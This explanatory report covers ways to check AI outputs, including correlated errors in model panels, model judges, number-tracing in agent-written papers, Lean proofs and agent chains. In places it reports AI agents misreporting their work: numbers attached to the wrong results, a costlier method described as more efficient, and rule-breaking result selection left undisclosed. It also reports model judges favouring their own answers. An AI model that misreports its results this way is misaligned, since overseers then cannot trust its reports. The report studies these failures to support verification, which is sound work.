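Liu and Yu's system and A2A-CaseVerify are research prototypes. Ghosh has published the code for version 0.1 of his protocol, along with a second verifier that agreed with the first on all 926 messages, but the software that connects the protocol to A2A still forwards these messages without checking them.

Some of the underlying methods are further along. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that two A2A development kits include tools for signing cards. These tools make signing easier, but their availability doesn't show how many companies sign their cards. Prakash says that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE, a system that gives programs within a company verifiable identities. SPIFFE could help establish which service signed a record, but it doesn't record what an agent wrote.

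Certificate Transparency already uses public Merkle logs to record the certificates that identify websites. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. Finding a false refund would be harder, because the log that supports a Proof-Carrying Message may be private, and the customer may never see the record.

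## Panels of models: when agreement is evidence and when it is not

Signed records cannot show whether the $120 refund was right. When nobody has the right answer, an easy check is to ask several models the same question and see whether they agree.

Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. A majority vote is therefore right 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single model.

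Independence here means that a mistake by one model makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. Models that share a reason for being wrong are not independent. If the county lowered the bridge's weight limit last week and every model learned from older web pages, they will all give the old limit of 18 tonnes, and asking ten more such models will not reveal the error.

Even a few such questions make a panel much less reliable. Suppose each of the three models is still right 90% of the time, but all three give the same wrong answer to 5% of questions and make their other mistakes independently. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time, down from 97.2% with full independence. The effect on unanimous answers is larger. At most one in 730 would be wrong with full independence, but about one in 17 is wrong with the shared mistakes.

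### Independently written programs

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran the first well-known test of whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written separately.

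Ganssle recounts in his newsletter for software engineers that each version of the program went through a million tests, and that many versions failed in the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the assumption that the versions failed independently, though only for the one problem they had studied. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

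Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The result is still easy to believe, because people who work separately can make mistakes on the same difficult case.

### Shared wrong answers

Language models have more in common than those programmers did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. This leaves out the many easy questions on which good models agree because both are right.

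| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent guessers too. But someone who gets a wrong answer from a vote among models has little reason to care whether the models copied a mistake or were misled by the same option.

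Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A user who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than they expect. One of Google's models and one of Writer's Palmyra models gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the models.

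Many of those models are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 more recent ones, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the worst 0.577. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. If models with these scores had made independent errors, their vote would have scored about 0.98.

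For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting could not identify which model was right. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The hardest questions suggest why, because they were hard for reasons that adding more models would not have fixed. Some depended on a document that the prompt did not include, or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models chose a more concrete option. One contained a mistake, an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)".

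### How many estimates a panel is worth

The correlation between errors determines how much a larger panel can add. Suppose there are *n* estimates whose errors all have the variance σ², and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have the variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

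*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average ρ of 0.77 between two models' errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and measured error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Leaving out questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data changed the average only to 0.78. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3.

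If 15 models had this correlation, they would be worth

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.77) = 15 / 11.78 ≈ 1.3

independent estimates. This is an illustration, since Spiro measured only three models, all of them now old. Other values of ρ give:

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 15 models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | At most 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | At most 2 |
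| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | At most 1.3 |

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because the unpredictability of the events adds to the correlation. If two forecasters each give an even chance to an event that then happens, both miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction, though neither has reasoned badly.

In another way, the formula overrates panels, because it leaves out any bias that all the members share. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their estimates cannot remove that shared bias.

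In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open models, about 350 from each model on each problem. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

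Averaging 30 answers from one model cut the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered around the right value, but each model's answers to a problem scattered around a wrong value, which differed between problems. This shared error made up about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

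Mixing models helped somewhat more. The correlation between single answers from different models was 0.59, and a team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models had in teams of their own copies. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than five answers from the most accurate model. Letting a model's copies read one another's answers cut their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

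The study tested small and medium-sized models with their reasoning modes turned off, so larger reasoning models might behave differently. In one clear exception, averaging reduced gpt-oss-20b's error by 21.7% on 15 problems about counting objects in containers. Averaging helps when a model's repeated answers vary a lot compared with the error they share.

### When agreement helps

The Colombian test also gives some support for voting, since the 15-model vote beat 11 of its 15 members. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better to follow the vote than to pick a model at random, which would have scored about 0.75 on average.

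Unanimity was a stronger sign that an answer was right. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five. Even if they chose the same wrong option on each of those five, 95% of the unanimous answers were right. But the models were unanimous on at most 100 of the 305 questions, so a lawyer who accepted only unanimous answers would still have had to research at least two thirds of the questions.

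Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. On a question with four options, two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will agree a third of the time. A calculation has far more possible wrong answers. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) asked five chatbots how much a deposit of $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Two gave the correct answer, $53,892.27, and the other three each gave a different wrong amount, so the most common answer was the correct one.

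That is a single example, and models that misread the interest rate in the same way would agree on a wrong amount. Across the benchmark's 500 tasks, pairs of models tended to be right or wrong on the same tasks, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.65. Herambourg and colleagues call the models partly complementary. By the formula above, five models with correlations in this range would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 2 independent ones, though that is better than Spiro's result.

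Most of that team works for Omni Calculator, whose software supplied the correct answers. The marking was also strict, and more than a third of the errors were in rounding or precision, which many users wouldn't mind.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can look for mistakes in the first one's work instead of answering the same question. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun (2026) compared reviewers on 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The documents were a mixture of code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks, and each contained five planted errors.

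Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session without the original conversation, found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference is statistically significant, and the mixed pair required no extra review.

But the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer instead of a different one. On the 29 documents for which all the reviews were available, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The detection rates by type of error also suggest that strength matters:

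| Planted error | Same model, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Missing context | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, found a smaller share than the original model for every type. GPT-5.4 found a larger share for every type, but Song did not test these differences for significance. In this table, the three outside models also received the original request, but the same-model reviewer did not.

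The best choice also depended on the kind of document. On code, the same model had a slightly higher F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) than GPT-5.4, at 40.7% against 37.2%, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% against the other model's 24.5%.

The two single-session reviews in the mixed pair found 85 errors between them, 35 of which appeared in both. Independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found about 96. The mixed pair therefore found some different errors, but fewer in total than independent reviewers would have.

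These figures are uncertain. A program counted the matches by comparing locations and keywords, and nobody checked the counts by hand. The program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of their correct findings. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the model's raw output. Other pairings of the recorded runs gave 45% to 57% for mixed pairs and 30% to 43% for same-model pairs, so the main comparison used one of the better results for each.

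A second model also makes its own mistakes. Of 1,995 false alarms by the outside reviewers, a keyword search linked 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of those, the reviewer claimed a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because it had never learned about it. An agent that automatically accepted such a review would replace a true statement with a false one.

### The same model with a different method

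A different method can catch more errors even when the model stays the same. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites an answer as a series of states before checking it. Each state lists what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question. Separate calls to a model then check whether each justification covers the whole change.

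The arithmetic is right in the argument "The limit is 18 tonnes and the lorry weighs 17 tonnes, so it can cross in November," so a judge that reads it as a whole may accept it. In Theoria's format, the conclusion can't follow unless an earlier state contains the claim that the 18-tonne limit applies in November. The system has to state and justify that claim, so the judge has an obvious place to check for evidence and can find out about the repair works.

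Saldivar and Slivinski compared the two approaches on 95 machine-written arguments, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search was the judge for both.

| Planted error | Arguments | Caught by Theoria | Caught by one overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
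| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The whole gain came from hidden premises and invented citations, the two types of error that the format makes easier to see. The researchers' theory predicted this pattern, which makes the result more convincing than the totals alone. However, they designed both the system and the test, and errors that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

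Theoria was also tested on 185 expert-level questions, with less impressive results. It accepted 105 answers, of which 91.4% were right. Two ordinary judges, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, did about as well when each accepted the 105 answers it was most confident in. But Theoria's mistakes were mostly different from theirs. Of the 14 errors made by Theoria or Opus, both made two, and of the 11 made by Theoria or Codex, both made four.

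Opus and Codex also shared four of 11 errors, so these few errors don't show that a new method adds more variety than a new model. If the errors had been spread randomly across the questions, each pair would have shared fewer than one on average. All three checks failed on the same two questions.

Still, combining different checks made the accepted answers more reliable. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and Opus accepted, 74 (96%) were right. But the pair accepted an answer to only 42% of the questions, compared with 57% for either alone.

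### Models as judges

Many developers use models to grade the work of other models, which is far cheaper than hiring people. Nguyen and Husain used a panel of models to judge the outcomes of their simulated attacks on a federation of agents. If a judge shares an error with the model it grades, it will approve answers that repeat that error.

Kim and colleagues showed this by using a strong model as the judge and marking other models' answers against its answers instead of the real answer key. Weaker models scored too high because the judge gave them credit for mistakes it also made. Some models from the judge's own company gained the most. Models better than the judge scored too low because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect.

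Judges may also favour their own answers for reasons other than shared mistakes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, so that a high rank for a good answer doesn't count as favouritism. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did not remove the bias. It was about 8% smaller when the judges were told who wrote each answer, so they seem to respond to something in the text itself.

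The effect can extend to related models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Across 7,489 decisions, the judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjusting for differences in the judges' strictness and the quality of the models' answers.

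Not every study finds such leniency. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for it in three model families and found differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, because models from the judge's own family may have written better answers. It also cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them. A panel that excludes every judge from the same company as the answer could therefore still be biased.

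Adding judges gives quickly diminishing returns:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the effective number of votes levelled off at between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the questions, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights.
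- The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.
- *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten possible panels of three from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

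These panels had higher effective numbers than the 1.3 in the forecasting example because the correlations were lower. The effective number depends on the task, so a company that relies on a panel should measure it on questions like its own, including some with known answers. The measurement is an average over many questions, so the company can't use it to tell whether a particular unanimous verdict rests on a shared mistake.

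Agreement alone also doesn't show why models agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because both saw the test questions in training, or because related training gave them the same habits. This is a problem for Marchal and colleagues' proposal to have a third agent settle disputes between two others. If the third agent runs a model closely related to one side's, it may repeat that side's error and make it the majority view.

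### Fresh sessions and outside evidence

The easiest way to make a second check different is to start a new session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that led to the mistake. Song's results give little support for this approach. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. A fresh session removes the influence of the conversation, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

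New evidence can fill those gaps. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better reliability on legal questions will have to come from better models or authoritative sources rather than consensus. On the question about a recent court ruling, one model with the text of the ruling would have had a better chance of answering correctly than 15 without it. A program can also do a calculation, compare a figure with the original file or check a formal proof without introducing a language model's misconceptions.

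The evidence also has to be independent. In the refund case, the shop could ask five models to review the decision. If all five read the courier's false record that the parcel was lost, they would all recommend paying the $120, and a sixth model from another company would do the same. A delivery photograph or a call to the customer's neighbour would be more useful, because neither depends on that record.

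## AI-written research: checking numbers against records and proofs by machine

Some AI outputs come with evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. When an AI agent runs an experiment and writes a paper about it, software can compare the paper with the files that record the experiment's results. When a model proves a theorem in a formal language, a small program can check every step.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

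*Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, had nine AI agents write follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The agents chose a direction, ran experiments and submitted 135 papers with their working files. A judge model passed only 21 of them on research integrity, which includes whether the paper matches the code and the recorded results. Commentators tend to call such failures fabrication.

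In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested that description. They first broke down the judge's 540 verdicts, four for each paper, into separate criteria. The papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only about 1% of the checks for overt cheating, such as typing a result directly into the code. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320.

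The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| The value has no source in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (for example, a setting) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values reported as something else. The share was 81% after adjusting for how the team chose its sample. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching value was a log entry showing that a step took 1.57 seconds. Another credited a new method with the baseline's score. The six numbers without a source may also be legitimate, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it or quote one from an earlier paper.

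Two of the paper's own authors assigned the labels, and they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined. Human researchers make similar mistakes to the agents'. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite statcheck, a program that recalculated about 250,000 results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

### How the checker traces a number

Automatically searching the agent's files for a number does not reliably show whether the number is supported. In the labelled samples, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of values that the team had deliberately made wrong. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so almost any short decimal will match one of them.

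Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the matching value in the files, such as a column heading or a file name. It ignores the agent's own prose and code, since a number in a draft is no evidence that an experiment produced it. The score for a match is

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Here *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words that label the value in the files. The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator stops long, general labels from matching everything. A number needs a score of at least 0.12 to pass.

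Suppose an agent tests a new method for estimating the weight of lorries from sensors on a bridge. The new method's mean error in winter is 0.538 tonnes, but the agent writes 0.412, which is the standard deviation of an older method's errors in summer. The checker counts 16 different words in the sentence and the text around it. The table compares this mistake with the correct number and with another mistake, in which the agent copies the older method's winter error.

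| Number in the paper | Label of the matching value | Words shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.538 (correct) | winter, new, method, mean, error | 5 | 0.31 |
| 0.412 (wrong) | summer, old, error, deviation | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.655 (wrong) | winter, old, method, mean, error | 4 | 0.24 |

A simple search accepts all three numbers. The checker's score rejects 0.412 but not 0.655, because the label for the older method's winter error differs from the correct label by one word. So the method is better at catching numbers taken from unrelated places than those taken from a neighbouring row.

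As a second test, to guard against coincidence, the checker repeats the search with ten false values close to the one in the paper. For 0.538, these run from 0.528 to 0.548 in steps of 0.002, leaving out 0.538 itself. The checker certifies the paper's value only if it scores higher than all ten. This test cut the share of false values certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The test gives little protection against the 0.655 mistake, because that value is in the files under a similar label.

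### Why an uncertified number may still be right

Excluding settings, the team had 211 labelled numbers. The checker certified 85 of them, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On papers that the team had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. After adjustment for the sampling, the checker certified only about a third of all traceable numbers (its recall).

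People could trace 80 of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify. A reader who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore wrongly reject those 80 along with the 46 unsupported ones. The checker often failed for simple reasons. When a sentence reports several results, the extra words lower each result's score. In a large table of similar results, false values can match as closely as the true one. Sometimes an unrelated log entry shared more words with the paper than the real source did.

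The team also gave the evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to judge each number. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 129 numbers that the team had not used to tune the methods, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest certifying what the checker can trace, then using a model to sort the rest for human review.

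Across 99 of the benchmark's papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers written by GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from only four papers. The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The judge applied only two or three criteria about the source of numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed the other numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they labeled too few of Opus's numbers to test it.

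### Traceable numbers and unsupported conclusions

A certified number matches a recorded result, but a paper whose numbers all pass the checker may still report a badly designed experiment or only the agent's best attempt. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the part of the selection that broke the task's rules.

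The conclusion may also contradict the numbers. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called The AI Scientist that tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its new method was more accurate but took more computation to run, and the agent still described the result as improved training efficiency. A log of the agent's actions would record which programs it ran, but would not link the claim of efficiency to the measurement that refutes it.

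Rasheed and colleagues therefore want agents to link each important claim to the evidence for and against it. They propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the linked evidence supports the claims, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much work an auditor needs to do to check it all.

Many research agents don't publish enough for either kind of audit. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Developers could also prevent many mistakes by having software insert each value into the agent's paper directly from the results file. The agent then can't copy a value from the wrong row, although it can still choose the wrong file.

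### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. The company grouped them into 372 families, which can each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

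To see how this works, take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. So if *a* and *b* are even, there are whole numbers *r* and *s* with

*a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*

The proof names the number that shows *a* + *b* is even, which is *r* + *s*, and then demonstrates that

*a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*)

In Lean, the author must justify each of these steps with a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step in the complete proof follows. If the author wrote *r* − *s* by mistake, the two sides would no longer match and the kernel would reject the proof.

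Authors rarely write every step by hand. They use search programs, and increasingly language models, to fill in the details. Faults in these tools don't make the result less reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A reader has to trust only the kernel and the computer that runs it. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and people have written independent checkers that can confirm its results.

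The kernel requires far less trust than a panel of models, which may share a misconception. The cryptographic proofs described earlier show that a host ran a particular model, whereas the validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

### The right proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model translates it into Lean but omits the requirement that the second number be prime. The formal statement is then only that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of a prime and some other whole number, which is trivial because any such number *n* equals 2 + (*n* − 2). The kernel would accept the proof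 even if the author named the theorem "goldbach", because it doesn't check whether a theorem's name fits its statement.

Definitions can also contain mistakes. If the file defines "prime" wrongly, a statement about primes can look correct to a mathematician but mean something else. A theorem may also include conditions that no number can satisfy, such as being both even and odd. Any conclusion follows from impossible conditions, so the kernel will accept a proof that has no practical content. Some of Lean's conventions also surprise newcomers, such as defining 3 − 5 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers.

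The reader must also check the axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three standard ones, but an author can add more, and could "prove" Goldbach's conjecture in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for parts of a proof that the author hasn't written yet. Another shortcut, "native_decide", runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code, so the reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. The command "#print axioms" lists everything a theorem assumes, including gaps left by "sorry". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses these limits in connection with an earlier OpenAI release.

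That release, in August 2026, contained ten results, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model formalized the argument for each in Lean. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, which contradicted OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean cannot detect missing citations because they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

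### The manuscripts after publication

The October release was less thoroughly checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, or about 156 of 372 if each family has one main result. The percentage does not show how many individual manuscripts were covered. More than half of the main results had only an ordinary written proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these proofs could contain errors.

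The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Reports differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) attributes the discovery to outside experts.

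Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised. This isn't an error rate, since nobody had carefully read the whole collection in a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

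The collection includes claims about some of the best-known problems in mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either when that article appeared, and checking such work often takes months or years. Infobae's November report describes withdrawals, corrections and experts' expectations, but does not mention independent confirmation of any particular result.

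Poor writing slows this work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Someone has to understand every page of a paper unless its result has a Lean proof. With a Lean proof, a specialist can accept the argument without following it and concentrate on the statement, its definitions and its axioms.

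Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, especially since formalization doesn't always take long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's claim that its model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours in September, then formalized and verified the solution in another 17. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs to the October collection. It also publishes corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so anyone who cites a manuscript should note which version they used.

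### Writing the statement in two languages

Software developers face a similar problem with formal specifications, which define what a program should do. A computer can check a program against its specification, but the specification may also be wrong if a model wrote it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to catch such mistakes without asking a person.

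One of their tasks is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so the answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. The researchers had Qwen3.6-Flash write a formal specification of this task 30 times, and only five were correct. The most common version, written eight times, accepted the right answer but also accepted −1 when the list contained a drop, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version. A faulty program that never looked at position 1 would return −1 for this list and pass under that version.

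Dai and colleagues instead make the model express the task in two formal languages that they build for the purpose. Software cuts ten of the model's draft specifications into fragments, in different places for each language, and turns the fragments into that language's building blocks. For the rule "if the list has a drop, the answer is a position in the list", one language might have a single block, "if the list has a drop, then …", with one gap to fill. The other might have one block for "if … then …", with two gaps, and another for "the list has a drop". Both can express the rule, but the model has to put it together differently in each.

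The model then writes ten specifications in each language. A solver, a program that can prove logical formulas equivalent, compares them across the two languages, and the method accepts only specifications with a proven match. The idea is that a correct specification will appear in both languages, while a mistake caused by a familiar way of writing the formula is less likely to appear in both.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of programming tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. They compared it with unchecked specifications, a vote, and a test that translates each specification into English and back.

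| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct, over the best alternative | 12.0% | 42.9% |
| Faulty programs rejected, with two languages | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Faulty programs rejected, with the best alternative | 92.8% | 78.3% |

On the harder tasks, the share of faulty programs that went undetected fell from 21.7% to 3.8%. These figures cover only accepted specifications that also allowed the correct answers. The researchers judged correctness by tests, so a specification could pass them all and still be wrong in an untested case. A further experiment showed that the gain depended on making the two languages structurally different.

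The same idea could help with Lean, although Dai and colleagues did not test it on mathematical theorems, for which a solver often can't decide whether two statements are equivalent. A model could write a second version of Goldbach's conjecture: for every even number *n* greater than 2, there is a smaller prime *p* such that *n* − *p* is also prime. The author would then have to derive this version from the first one. If the first were the faulty statement that doesn't require a second prime, the derivation would be as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture itself, so the author would soon notice that something was wrong.

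This check fails if both versions contain the same mistake, for example because the manuscript is ambiguous. A mathematician would still need to read at least one of the formal statements and the definitions it uses.

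## Chains of agents: how a false claim survives later checks

A checker can trace the numbers in an AI-written paper because the agent's files are still there. But in a chain of agents, each agent often receives only the previous agent's text. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied what happens to a wrong number when the agents in such a chain pass on no sources, confidence scores or record of where a figure came from.

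### From a wrong figure to an approved report

In their example, four agents write a report on the aircraft maker Boeing. The researcher agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, although the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. The writer agent describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent has no source documents, so it can check only whether the report is internally consistent, and it approves the report.

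The 8.3% rise implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The correct figure would have meant a 4% fall by the example's arithmetic, so the report's conclusion is the opposite of the truth. If a fifth agent then advised investors to sell because of cost pressure, its advice would contain no number to look up.

Singh and Pawar describe the error as passing through four states:

| State | In the example |
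|---|---|
| Raw fact | Costs were $71.2 billion |
| Derived | Costs rose by 8.3% |
| Narrative | Supply problems pushed up costs |
| Invisible | The reviewer has approved the report |

They treat this as a Markov process, which means that an error's chance of reaching the next state depends only on its present state. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the chances that an error escapes a check at each of the three handoffs, its chance of escaping all three is

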